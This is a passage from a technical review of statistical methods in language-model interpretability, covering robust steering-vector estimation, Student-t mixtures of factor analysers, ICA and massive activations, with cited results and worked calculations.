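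A simplified example suggests why. Suppose activations have 4,096 independent Gaussian coordinates with variance 1, the two class means are 30 apart, and 20% of the pairs have swapped labels. A correct example then lies about 64 from its group's mean, and a swapped one about 68. Robust methods respond very differently to this small gap:

- The ordinary mean gives a steering vector of length 18 instead of 30.
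- Geometric medians give 18.6. They weight each point by one over its distance, so a swapped example still has about 94% of the weight of a correct one.
- The median of means fails because wrong examples end up in nearly every group. With groups of 10, 89% contain at least one, and a typical group average is as biased as the overall mean.
- Trimming each coordinate fails because no single value is extreme. If the difference between the classes is spread evenly, a swapped example is displaced by less than half a standard deviation in each coordinate.
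- Removing the farthest fifth of the points restores nearly the full length. The squared distances of correct and swapped examples differ by 540, about six times their standard deviation, so there is hardly any overlap.

Quantum entropy scoring would also succeed in this example, because the swapped labels create one direction with far more variance than the others. In the real data, it often found no outliers. Anderson and colleagues attribute this to non-Gaussian activations and to having fewer examples than dimensions. A shortage of examples cannot be the whole explanation, since the results were much the same with 8,068 pairs. Real prompts also differ in topic and wording, which creates many directions of high variance even in clean data.

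The distance rule also becomes less reliable as more labels are swapped. In the simplified example, the gap between the squared distances is $(1-2\epsilon)\lVert\theta\rVert^2$. With 40% of labels swapped, the gap falls to 180, only two standard deviations, which is consistent with the estimator's weaker results at that level.

The Lee–Valiant estimator also needs the wrong examples to be far from the right ones. In one test, Anderson and colleagues replaced some pairs with pairs for a different behaviour, which changes the steering vector's direction as well as its length. The estimator largely corrected these changes when the two behaviours had roughly opposite steering vectors, but its results were inconsistent when the vectors were similar, with cosines of about 0.8. When wealth-seeking data was mixed with power-seeking data, the estimator gave less weight to the correct, wealth-seeking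 examples, and its vector ended up closer to the power-seeking vector than the ordinary mean was.

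## Do heavy-tailed mixture models find concepts better than Gaussian ones?

A steering vector summarises each class by one mean, and whitening summarises a whole layer by one covariance. If the activations form thousands of small groups, even perfect estimates of the means and covariance describe none of the groups well. A mixture model gives each group its own centre and spread. But outliers can distort these estimates in a Gaussian mixture, just as they can when a single Gaussian is fitted to the whole layer, so a mixture with heavier tails might work better.

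### A centre and a few directions for each region

With 4,096 coordinates, a full covariance matrix has 8.4 million separate entries, far too many to estimate for thousands of regions. A *factor analyser* replaces it with a few directions and some noise. In region $k$, it models an activation as

$$x=\mu_k+W_kz+\varepsilon,\qquad z\sim\mathcal N(0,I),\quad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,\Psi)$$

where $\mu_k$ is the region's centre, the columns of $W_k$ are its local directions, and $\Psi$ is a diagonal matrix of noise variances. The region's covariance is therefore $W_kW_k^\top+\Psi$. With ten directions, $W_k$ has only 40,960 entries. Rotating its columns among themselves leaves the covariance unchanged, so the model identifies the subspace that they span but not the individual directions.

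To decompose an activation, one finds the region with the highest responsibility and estimates the activation's position within it:

$$\hat z=(I+W_k^\top\Psi^{-1}W_k)^{-1}W_k^\top\Psi^{-1}(x-\mu_k)$$

The estimate $\hat z$ comes from a least-squares fit that gives noisy coordinates less weight and shrinks the result towards the centre. The reconstruction is $\mu_k+W_k\hat z$. In one region of Llama-3.1-8B, moving an activation towards the centre made words for genres such as "thriller" and "sitcom" more likely. Moving it along single local directions raised the probability of words about fantasy, television series or detective stories.

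### What the Gaussian version found in language models

Shafran and colleagues trained each mixture on 100 million activations, with ten directions per region and one $\Psi$ shared by all regions. They set the initial centres with K-means, which assigns each point to the nearest of a fixed number of centres. Some regions covered a single word in different contexts, and others covered a broad topic. Of the 670 regions they checked, 61% shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours, so a concept often extends over several regions.

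They then tested whether the mixture could locate information that the model uses. One benchmark, RAVEL, tests for attributes of an entity, such as its continent. Another, MCQA, tests for the position of the correct answer in a multiple-choice question. These are some of the accuracies, in percent; DAS is the strongest supervised method in the comparison:

| Task | PCA | SAE | Mixture | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
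| Continent, Gemma-2-2B | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 84.2 |
| Continent, Llama-3.1-8B | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 81.1 |
| Answer position, Gemma-2-2B | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 92.0 |
| Answer position, Llama-3.1-8B | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 91.7 |

For this test, Shafran and colleagues fitted small mixtures to the benchmark's own training examples. The mixtures beat the SAEs on every task, but the SAEs were at a disadvantage because they had been trained on general text. A single factor analyser matched the mixture on RAVEL, so having several regions didn't help there, but it reached only about 35% on the multiple-choice task. The local directions also mattered on that task, where accuracy in Gemma fell from 80% to 39% when the method could use only the centres.

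In steering, the large mixtures roughly doubled the SAEs' median score in Gemma and raised it by about a third in Llama, except at layer 8. The score combines how clearly the target concept appears with how fluent the text is. The kind of intervention mattered a great deal. For mixtures, Shafran and colleagues moved the activation part of the way to the centre:

$$x'=(1-\alpha)\,x+\alpha\,\mu_k$$

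In a separate test in Gemma, this scored 0.24, while adding the centre as a steering vector scored 0.12. SAE features, added in the usual way, scored 0.20. Each method steered towards the concepts it had found, so part of the difference may come from the concepts themselves. Prompting and a supervised steering method did better than all three.

### Did outlier tokens affect these results?

Shafran and colleagues describe no special treatment of first tokens or other outliers. One of their results suggests that outliers may have affected the comparison with SAEs. They report the squared reconstruction error per coordinate:

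| Llama-3.1-8B | SAE | K-means, 1,000 centres | Mixture, 1,000 regions | Mixture, 32,000 regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 8 | 0.023 | 0.007 | 0.005 | 0.004 |
| Layer 22 | 0.038 | 0.086 | 0.064 | 0.045 |

According to the paper's text, SAEs had the lower error in all settings, but at layer 8 the SAE did worse than plain K-means. The SAE's error there may come mostly from start tokens rather than being spread over ordinary ones. The SAE came from Llama Scope, whose developers left out start and end tokens during training. Start tokens have nearly identical activations, so one centre can represent them all, while an SAE that wasn't trained on them may reconstruct them very badly. Missing a single value of 300 on one token in about 1,200 would explain the whole gap between the SAE and the smaller mixture. This is a guess, because the paper doesn't report errors by token, but it would be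 easy to check.

### How the method ranks in MAxBench

Results are less favourable on another benchmark, *MAXBENCH* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026), which tests concepts with many members, such as animals, countries and days of the week. Each method provides a region or set of directions for a concept. The researchers sample points from it, move the model's activations towards those points, and have another language model judge the generated text. The overall score, from 0 to 2, is the harmonic mean of four ratings: whether the concept appears, how fluent the text is, whether it follows the instruction, and how many different members of the concept it mentions.

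| Model | Mixture of factor analysers | SAE | Single factor analyser | Concept mean plus random noise | Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 1.40 | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.92 | 1.25 | 1.45 | 0.63 | 1.75 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.84 | 1.12 | 1.23 | 0.32 | 1.71 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 1.30 | 0.89 | 1.25 | 0.31 | 1.61 |

The mixture beat the SAEs in two models and lost to them in the other two. A single factor analyser did better than the mixture in three of the four models, but it had the advantage of being fitted to examples of the concept. The mixture's 9,000 regions were trained on general text, and Appapogu and colleagues used the concept examples only to choose one region.

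That choice may explain the uneven results. For days of the week, the mixture scored 0.32 in Llama and between 1.34 and 1.55 in the other models. Shafran and colleagues found that a concept can extend over several regions. In that case, one region covers only part of the concept, and the best match may represent something else.

The comparison with SAEs also partly reflects a difference in centring, because the mixture's samples were centred on a region's centre and the SAE's on zero. Appapogu and colleagues found that centring the samples on the concept's mean accounted for much of the performance of methods that estimate a subspace. In Gemma-3-1B, even random noise around that mean scored as well as the mixture.

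The mixtures' training data included every token of the text, along with any massive activations. Neither benchmark included a comparison with a mixture trained without massive activations or with one that had heavier tails.

### How heavy tails use up Gaussian components

A Gaussian mixture can approximate a heavy-tailed group by combining several Gaussians, but its components then no longer correspond to groups. Beraha, Argiento and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *Bayesian Mixtures Models with Repulsive and Attractive Atoms*, using 200 points from two Student-t distributions with three degrees of freedom, centred at −5 and +5. They fitted three Gaussian mixtures with different prior assumptions about how the centres are arranged, and estimated the number of components in each from the data.

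| Expected arrangement of centres | Gaussian components used | Clusters found |
|---|---|---|
| Independent of each other | 3 to 8 | 3 |
| Far apart | 2 | 2 |
| In groups, with each group counted as one cluster | 25 to 40 | 2 |

The ordinary mixture, with independent centres, found a false third cluster because a very wide component near zero collected points between the two real clusters and some at the far right. The mixture that kept its centres apart found the right clusters but fitted the tails poorly. The model that used 25 to 40 components was designed to build each cluster out of many Gaussians, so its count doesn't show how many unnecessary components an ordinary mixture would use.

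Beraha and colleagues cite a proof that, when the components have the wrong shape, the number of clusters found by a standard Bayesian mixture grows without limit as the sample grows. This happens because fitting the true density more closely takes more and more Gaussians. In their data on the velocities of 4,206 galaxies, the ordinary mixture sometimes used more than 16 clusters, while the other two levelled off at about seven.

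These examples are one-dimensional, and we can calculate that the pressure to add components is much stronger in high dimensions. Suppose a group's tokens differ in scale, so that a token's squared distance from the centre is $D\,r^2$. If a Gaussian has variance $s^2$ in every direction, the token's log-likelihood falls short of the best possible value by

$$\frac D2\left(\rho-1-\ln\rho\right),\qquad \rho=\frac{r^2}{s^2}$$

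Suppose a Gaussian has variance $s^2$ in every dimension, and a token's squared distance from its centre, divided by the number of dimensions, is $r^2$. When $r^2$ is 20% larger than $s^2$, the token's log-likelihood is lower than under a Gaussian with variance $r^2$, by 0.009 nats in one dimension and 8.8 nats in 1,000 dimensions. In a 1,000-dimensional Student-t group with three degrees of freedom, $r^2$ differs by a factor of up to 22 among the middle 90% of tokens. If a single Gaussian with the group's overall variance is used, the loss for the median token is about 140 nats. Keeping the loss below 9 nats for all of these tokens would take about nine Gaussians with the same centre and different widths, although they all describe one group.

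The mixtures of Shafran and colleagues cannot do exactly this because all their regions share the same $\Psi$. One region can be wider than another only along its ten local directions. Tokens far out in other directions would need regions with different centres, which could look like separate concepts. The number of regions is fixed in advance, so these regions would replace others.

### Deriving the Student-t mixture

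A Student-t component describes the variation in scale directly. It gives each token a hidden *precision* $w$, which is high for tokens near the centre and low for distant ones:

$$w\sim\text{Gamma}\!\left(\tfrac\nu2,\tfrac\nu2\right),\qquad x\mid w\sim\mathcal N\!\left(\mu,\tfrac{\Sigma}{w}\right)$$

The average of $w$ is 1, and the degrees of freedom $\nu$ determine how much it varies. This is the elliptical model from earlier with $r=1/\sqrt w$. Averaging over all values of $w$ gives the Student-t density

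$$t(x)\propto|\Sigma|^{-1/2}\left(1+\frac{d^2}{\nu}\right)^{-(\nu+D)/2},\qquad d^2=(x-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)$$

For a distant token, the log density falls with the logarithm of the distance instead of with the squared distance. As $\nu$ grows, $w$ approaches 1 and the component approaches a Gaussian.

We never observe $w$, but the activation provides information about it. Multiplying the Gamma density by the Gaussian density, and keeping only the factors that contain $w$, gives

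$$p(w\mid x)\propto w^{(\nu+D)/2-1}\,e^{-w(\nu+d^2)/2}$$

This is another Gamma distribution. Its mean is

$$\hat w=\frac{\nu+D}{\nu+d^2}$$

which is the weight that the Student-t version of Maronna's estimator uses. To fit a mixture, one alternates between two steps. The first computes every token's responsibility $R_{ik}$ and weight $\hat w_{ik}$ for each component. The second maximises the expected log-likelihood with these values fixed. For component $k$, the part that depends on the centre and scatter is

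$$-\frac12\sum_i R_{ik}\left[\ln|\Sigma_k|+\hat w_{ik}\,(x_i-\mu_k)^\top\Sigma_k^{-1}(x_i-\mu_k)\right]$$

Setting its derivatives to zero gives the updates

$$\mu_k=\frac{\sum_iR_{ik}\hat w_{ik}\,x_i}{\sum_iR_{ik}\hat w_{ik}},\qquad
\Sigma_k=\frac{\sum_iR_{ik}\hat w_{ik}\,(x_i-\mu_k)(x_i-\mu_k)^\top}{\sum_iR_{ik}}$$

If all the weights equal 1, these updates are the same as those for a Gaussian mixture. The degrees of freedom have no closed-form update, but a one-dimensional numerical search can find them.

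The table gives the weight for several tokens in 1,000 dimensions, with $\nu=3$ and a component whose scatter is 1 in every direction:

| Token | Squared distance | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,000 | 1.00 |
| Ordinary, except for a value of 10 along one direction | 1,099 | 0.91 |
| Three times the ordinary length | 9,000 | 0.11 |
| Ordinary, except for a massive activation of 1,000 | 1,000,999 | 0.001 |

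The massive token's pull on the centre is its weight times its displacement, 0.001 × 1,000, or about 1. An ordinary token's pull in that coordinate is about the same.

### Massive activations need a component of their own

The weighting protects the scatter less than the centre because the scatter depends on the squared displacement. After weighting, the massive token still adds about 1,000 to the sum for its coordinate, while an ordinary token adds about 1. If 1% of the component's tokens are like this, the scatter in that coordinate grows with every update, as it did with Tyler's estimator. This makes the massive tokens seem less distant, so their weight rises from 0.001 to 0.90. By then, the centre has moved by 9, almost as far as the ordinary mean.

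This happens once aligned outliers exceed roughly $1/D$ of the component's tokens, the threshold derived earlier. A mixture can instead give the outliers a separate component. If that component holds 1% of the tokens, its small weight lowers each outlier's log-likelihood by $\ln 100$, or 4.6 nats. Assigning an outlier to the undistorted Student-t component lowers its log-likelihood by about 3,460 nats compared with an ordinary token, and with a Gaussian component the drop is about 500,000 nats. A separate component also fits better than a stretched one, by about 4.5 nats per token on average.

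A good fit of either a Gaussian or a Student-t mixture will therefore have a component for the massive activations. Whether training finds such a fit depends on where it starts. Starting from k-means helps because the tokens with massive activations account for 91% of the squared spread in the example, so giving them a centre reduces the k-means error more than any other choice. Student-t components thus offer little advantage for massive activations. They may instead help with ordinary groups whose tokens differ moderately in scale.

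### One tail parameter for all directions

A Student-t component has one precision per token, so it assumes equally heavy tails in every direction. Rare concepts may not fit this assumption, because their tails are heavy mainly along their own directions. As the table shows, a token ten standard deviations out along one direction keeps 91% of its weight. When the component does reduce a token's weight, it does so in all directions.

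The fitted $\nu$ can also hide such tails. If activations have 1,000 independent directions, each with an excess kurtosis of 100, their squared distances average 1,000 with a standard deviation of about 320. A Student-t distribution with about 24 degrees of freedom matches that spread, but its excess kurtosis is only 0.3 in every direction. An analyst who looked only at $\nu$ would conclude that the activations were almost Gaussian.

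### Deep Student-t mixtures and where they have worked

A *t-factor analyser* gives a factor analyser heavy tails by dividing the variance of both the local coordinates $z$ and the noise $\varepsilon$ by the hidden precision. Activations in the region then follow exactly a Student-t distribution with scatter $W_kW_k^\top+\Psi$, so the method remains practical with thousands of coordinates.

In *Robust Deep Mixture Models*, Wu and McLachlan (2026) stack several layers of factor analysers, each with its own set of components. A data point follows a path that uses one component from each layer. Two layers with five and four components give 20 paths, but the model needs only seven free probabilities instead of 19 because the layers choose their components independently. All layers in a path share a single precision, so a point that fits the path badly has less influence on every layer, and each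 path still has an exact Student-t distribution with its own degrees of freedom. In simulations with heavy tails or contaminated data, the model recovered the degrees of freedom accurately and clustered better than the Gaussian version.

Xu, Xing and Wang (2026) apply the same idea to images in *Pro-t-VaDE*. A neural network first compresses each image into a short code, and a Student-t mixture describes the codes. The network and the mixture train together, and the weight $\hat w$ reduces the influence of distant codes on the cluster centres. They tested the method on pictures of handwritten digits and clothing with added Cauchy noise, which has infinite variance. Over five random seeds, it assigned more images to the right cluster than the strongest alternative did, by 7.9 percentage points for digits and 11.6 points for clothing. The gain for clothing is uncertain, with a 95% confidence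 interval from 3.2 to 20.0 points.

The fitted degrees of freedom depended on more than the noise level. For digits, they fell as expected, from about 10 on clean images to about 4 at the highest noise level, but for clothing they rose with the noise. Xu and colleagues suggest that the clothing categories were already varied, and that giving noisy images less weight made the clusters more compact.

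They also tested the method on brain scans, where it produced better-separated clusters than the alternatives. It never merged two clusters into one in 118 runs, whereas a diffusion-based method did so in 16 runs. The Gaussian mixture did so in only two, so heavier tails were not essential for avoiding merges. Each training step took about 20% longer than with the Gaussian mixture.

None of these experiments used a language model's activations. In the image experiments, training could also adjust the network's codes to fit the mixture, whereas interpretability researchers work with activations that are already fixed. The case for Student-t mixtures in interpretability therefore rests on theory and other kinds of data.

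### How to test them on activations

A direct test would fit Gaussian and Student-t factor analysers to the same activations, with the same number of regions and local directions and the same K-means starting points. It should repeat the comparison after removing extreme tokens, and again after also centring the remaining tokens and scaling them to equal length. The arguments above predict different results depending on where the heavy tails come from:

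| Main source of the tails | Fitted $\nu$ without extreme tokens | Student-t advantage without extreme tokens | Advantage after equalising lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few massive activations | High | None | None |
| Tokens that differ in scale | Low | Remains | Shrinks |
| Particular concept directions | High | Small | Small |

If equalising the lengths removed most of the advantage, researchers could keep the Gaussian mixture and normalise the tokens first, which is simpler.

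A model can gain likelihood on new text by fitting the tails without finding better concepts, so likelihood alone would not be enough to judge the result. Freeing regions that would otherwise fit the tails may not help either, since Shafran and colleagues found no consistent improvement in steering when they went from 1,000 regions to 32,000. The multiple-choice task is a more promising test because it depended heavily on the local directions, which come from the scatter, and heavy tails distort the scatter more than the centre. Researchers could also check whether the same regions recur across random seeds, and whether fewer neighbouring regions share a theme when the components have heavier tails.

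## When is an extreme value the concept itself?

Robust estimators discount extreme values because they may be contamination. But a rare concept can also produce extreme values, with no effect on most tokens and a very large effect on a few. A robust estimator may then discard the concept the researcher is looking for, as when the Lee–Valiant estimator gave less weight to the correct, wealth-seeking examples.

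### How much of a rare concept survives?

Suppose activations have 1,000 independent Gaussian directions with variance 1, and a concept adds 20 along one of them on 0.1% of tokens. The concept contributes a variance of

$$20^2\times0.001\times0.999\approx0.4$$

This raises the direction's variance only to 1.4, so PCA would rank it below any direction with a variance of 2. Its kurtosis, however, rises from 3 to

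$$\frac{3+6\times0.4+159}{1.4^2}\approx84$$

In the numerator, the 3 comes from the Gaussian values, the 159 from the concept, and the middle term from the two together.

The table shows how much of the concept each robust method would keep, calculated as the scatter along the concept's direction relative to the scatter along the other directions.

| Method | Relative scatter |
|---|---|
| Ordinary covariance | 1.4 |
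| Covariance without tokens over five times the median length | 1.4 |
| Tyler's estimator | 1.3 |
| Spatial signs | 1.3 |
| MCD, exact solution with 75% of tokens | 1.0 |
| Wrapping, if the concept occupies a single coordinate | 1.0 |

A token with the concept has a squared length of about 1,400, compared with 1,000 for an ordinary token. Ordinary squared lengths vary by only about 45, so the MCD excludes practically every token with the concept. Tyler's estimator and spatial signs only reduce a token's weight in proportion to its squared distance, so an extra 400 matters little on top of the 1,000 from the other directions. Wrapping replaces the value 20 with the median, but it would keep most of the concept if the concept were spread evenly over all coordinates, because each would then change by only about 0.6.

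Averages differ in the same way. If the concept occurs on one token in 100, the mean over all tokens shifts by 0.2 and the geometric median by 0.17. If the concept also occupies only one coordinate, the coordinate-wise median shifts by just 0.013, losing 94% of the signal. So the objection is serious for coordinate-wise medians, trimming and the MCD, but much weaker for methods that reweight whole tokens in high dimensions.

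### Why discovery depends on heavy tails

*Independent component analysis* (ICA) assumes that activations are a linear mixture $x=As$ of independent sources $s$ and tries to recover the sources. Whitening leaves $z=Qs$, where $Q$ is an unknown rotation. If the sources are Gaussian, the density of $z$ is

$$p(z)\propto e^{-\lVert z\rVert^2/2}$$

This depends only on the length of $z$, so every rotation fits equally well, and no amount of data can reveal the original directions.

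Heavy tails remove this ambiguity because, as shown earlier, mixing independent components lowers the excess kurtosis. If two sources each have an excess kurtosis of 81, the direction halfway between them has an excess kurtosis of 40.5. Searching for the directions with the heaviest tails therefore recovers the sources.

Independent component analysis (ICA) can search for non-Gaussian directions without letting single extreme values dominate. FastICA, a widely used algorithm, often measures non-Gaussianity with $\log\cosh s$, which grows roughly linearly when $|s|$ is large. A value of 20 contributes about 19.3 to this measure, but 160,000 to a fourth moment.

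Sparse coding needs heavy tails for a similar reason. Suppose we penalised the codes $z$ by their squared length, which corresponds to assuming that they are Gaussian. For any rotation $R$, we could replace the dictionary $W_{\text{dec}}$ with $W_{\text{dec}}R$ and the codes with $R^\top z$ without changing the reconstruction or the penalty. An L1 penalty corresponds to the heavier-tailed Laplace distribution. Rotating the code (1, 0) by 45° gives (0.71, 0.71) and raises this penalty from 1 to 1.41, so the L1 penalty favours the sparse code.

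### What ICA finds in language models

Researchers first applied ICA to word embeddings, which assign each word a fixed vector. *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings* (2022) reports that the components were mostly semantic, nearly binary, and meaningful in only one direction. *Transforming Hidden States into Binary Semantic Features* (2024) extended the approach to Llama 3 70B, where one component represented grammar. We would expect one-sided components if concepts are either absent or present. If the heavy tails came only from differences in scale between tokens, both tails would be equally heavy.

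The most thorough study, *ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026), analysed one million activations per layer from GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B, scaling each activation to length one before centring and whitening. With this scaling, FastICA met its strict convergence test in 8 of GPT-2's 12 layers, compared with only 2 without it. Removing extreme activation lengths thus made heavy-tailed directions easier to find.

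They also measured kurtosis across tokens along different kinds of directions. Random directions were close to Gaussian, SAE feature directions had heavier tails, and ICA components had the heaviest. This pattern is expected if activations combine many independent, heavy-tailed components. The SAE result is more informative because ICA searches for heavy tails, while SAE training does not directly reward them.

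A search for heavy-tailed directions can find spurious ones even in Gaussian data. In $D$ whitened dimensions, a direction that points at one of $n$ tokens gives that token a value of about $\sqrt D$, which adds $D^2/n$ to the kurtosis. With a million tokens, the added kurtosis is about 0.6 for GPT-2 and 5 for Gemma. The GPT-2 components that Liu and Han describe in detail had excess kurtosis between 23 and 298, far too high for this effect to explain.

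To test whether the components were interpretable, experts examined 50 random components from each model. They found a label for 142 of the 150 and were highly confident in 127. One GPT-2 component responded to the word "after". It scored −22.7 in "The puppy ran after the ball" and +1.5 at the same position when "through" replaced "after". Another responded to the language of video games. A second expert then tested the 127 confident labels on new prompts and judged that the results supported 121 of them and partly supported the other 6. ICA components are therefore often interpretable, but this result doesn't show that they are more interpretable than random directions or SAE features, which the experts did not label in the same way.

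On the benchmark SAEBench, classifiers using a few ICA components were competitive with those using SAE features and consistently better than those using principal components. PCA and ICA both produce at most as many directions as there are coordinates, so ICA's advantage over PCA supports choosing directions by non-Gaussianity instead of variance. This limit is ICA's main disadvantage compared with SAEs, which can learn many more directions.

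Searching for components with high kurtosis, however, favours single words and short phrases over concepts that depend on a longer passage. Liu and Han measured how many preceding tokens a component needed before it responded, and found that components with heavier tails tended to need fewer, with rank correlations between −0.41 and −0.50.

### Do models use their extreme values?

In image networks, the largest activations appear to matter most. *Why CNN Features Are not Gaussian* (Chapman and Farvardin, 2024) studied three convolutional networks on four image datasets. Gaussian curves fitted the activations poorly after the first layer examined, and by the third the histograms were no longer bell-shaped. Removing the highest activations destroyed classification accuracy, while removing low ones did little harm.

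That comparison is somewhat unfair, because zeroing a large value changes the activation more than zeroing a small one. In a second, more convincing test, Chapman and Farvardin capped the highest values instead of removing them, and accuracy still fell further than when they zeroed an equal number of random values. The network therefore depends on how large these values are as well as on which ones are active. Chapman and Farvardin also report that tails lengthen with depth, but in their printed formula the parameter they track only rescales the data. The changing histograms are better evidence.

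An extreme value can also have a meaning when it is nearly constant. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, studied the last layer of eight models on 50,000 text fragments. They counted a coordinate as an outlier dimension if its median value was among the most extreme 1% of all values in the layer. They then set these coordinates to zero:

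| Model | Outlier dimensions | Next-token accuracy | Accuracy without them | Distinct tokens predicted | Distinct tokens without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 36 | 43.0% | 34.3% | 7,504 | 11,116 |
| Mistral-7B | 28 | 46.6% | 41.9% | 6,334 | 7,098 |
| Llama-3-8B | 12 | 49.2% | 41.8% | 8,034 | 12,030 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 24 | 52.1% | 41.0% | 8,317 | 13,320 |
| Qwen-14B | 38 | 49.9% | 32.2% | 8,171 | 11,233 |
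| OPT-13B | 4 | 42.7% | 42.5% | 7,911 | 9,026 |
| Gemma-9B | 6 | 48.4% | 48.0% | 8,229 | 8,539 |
| Stable-12B | 23 | 49.4% | 30.2% | 8,029 | 1,821 |

Zeroing the same number of random coordinates never changed accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points. In the first five models, the outlier dimensions made common words more likely predictions. When the researchers kept only these dimensions in Pythia-12B, it predicted "the" for 15,272 of the fragments. Of the last three models, OPT and Gemma hardly used their outlier dimensions, while Stable-12B depended on them for some other purpose.

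Macocco and colleagues also examined cases where Pythia correctly predicted a less common word, such as "States". The outlier dimensions still added about 5 to the score of "the", which multiplies its odds by roughly 150 relative to a word whose score they leave unchanged, and the other coordinates had to outweigh this. The outlier dimensions thus raise the scores of common words by a nearly constant amount. Subtracting their average before an analysis is reasonable for finding what distinguishes one text from another, but it would hide this part of how the model predicts words.

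### Concepts that are active most of the time

A direction can also be meaningful without heavy tails. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) studies *dense features*, which it defines as SAE features that fire on more than 10% of tokens. These look like training failures because an SAE is supposed to learn features that fire rarely.

One experiment on Gemma 2 2B removed the subspace spanned by the dense features from the activations and trained a new SAE on what remained. The new SAE learned far fewer dense features. Removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of other features did not have this effect, so the dense features reflect something in the activations themselves.

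Many dense features form pairs that point in nearly opposite directions, one for positive and one for negative values along the same line. Some pairs tracked a token's position in its sentence, paragraph or text. Others influenced how spread out the model's next-token probabilities were, or made words with a particular first letter more likely.

One pair lay largely along PC1, with a cosine similarity above 0.75, but had no obvious meaning. Sun and colleagues (2025) could explain fewer than half of the dense features. Their results show that some concepts are active on a large share of tokens, so a search for rare extremes could easily miss them.

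### Can we separate constants from content?

The best reply to the rare-concept objection is that massive activations, unlike a concept's activations, hardly depend on the text's content. Researchers can therefore set aside the extreme values that stay nearly constant across texts and keep those that vary with content.

Kurtosis alone is not enough to make this distinction. If each text has 1,024 tokens and a massive activation at the first, these activations occur on about 0.1% of tokens, as often as the concept in the example, and both produce a heavy tail on one side. One has to compare the extreme tokens across texts, as *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) does by computing cosine similarities between first-token activations. Sun and colleagues (2026) compared positions instead, and found that tokens that produced massive activations when placed first rarely did so at later positions.

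Position is therefore a good guide in some models. Delisle and Tan measured PC1's share of the variance after excluding the first position and special tokens, such as the start-of-text token. When they replaced PC1 values with averages, as described earlier, position averages damaged predictions less than the overall average did. We calculated the last column, which gives the share of the overall average's damage that position averages avoided.

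| Model | PC1's share of variance, all tokens | Without first and special tokens | Damage avoided by position averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 97% | 4% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 3% | 100% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77% | 15% | 98% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96% | 92% | 74% |
| Pythia-160M | 92% | 88% | 65% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 68% |

In the first three models, position accounts for nearly everything the model uses from PC1. In the Pythia models, as in Qwen, later tokens also have extreme values. Using the position averages prevented only 26% of the damage in Pythia-6.9B.

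Token length works in more models because it does not depend on where the extremes occur. It also rarely removes a concept by mistake. In $D$ directions with variance 1, a token with a concept of strength $a$ has a length of about $\sqrt{D+a^2}$. A cutoff at $c$ times the median length therefore removes it only if

$$a>\sqrt{(c^2-1)\,D}$$

With $c=5$ and $D=1{,}000$, the concept would have to be 155 standard deviations from the mean to reach the cutoff. In real activations, a strong concept along a high-variance direction could reach it sooner, but the margin is still large.

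The right cutoff varies between layers. In the early layer of Qwen3-8B discussed above, the choice of cutoff made no difference. But at layer 30, near the end of the model, Delisle and Tan found that a cutoff of 20 times the median removed no tokens, and PC1 kept 75% of the variance. Cutoffs of 5 and 10 times the median reduced its share to 8%. Length also cannot identify an outlier dimension that is large on every token, because such a dimension makes all the tokens' vectors longer.

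A token's value along PC1 may provide little information beyond the length of its activation vector. In Pythia-1.4B, the correlation between the two was above 0.999, so they were practically the same measurement. PC1 also captures little of the content. Across the models tested, it explained only 2% to 6% of the variance in the model's uncertainty about the next token, compared with 62% to 76% for the full activation.

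Alignment with PC1 helps identify SAE features that may be artefacts, but it doesn't prove that they are. In the GPT-2 SAEs trained with an L1 penalty, for instance, most partly aligned features recurred across runs, so excluding every aligned feature could remove some that also represent content. PC1 bypass avoids having to choose which features to exclude by removing only the shared direction, although this also removes any content along that direction.

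Even a nearly constant extreme value can vary by a large amount in absolute terms. Replacing the value with its average, as in the LLaMA2 experiments described earlier, shows whether the model uses that variation, while token length and position do not. For a model like Qwen, a fairer test would use a separate average for line breaks, for full stops and for each other kind of token where the extremes occur.
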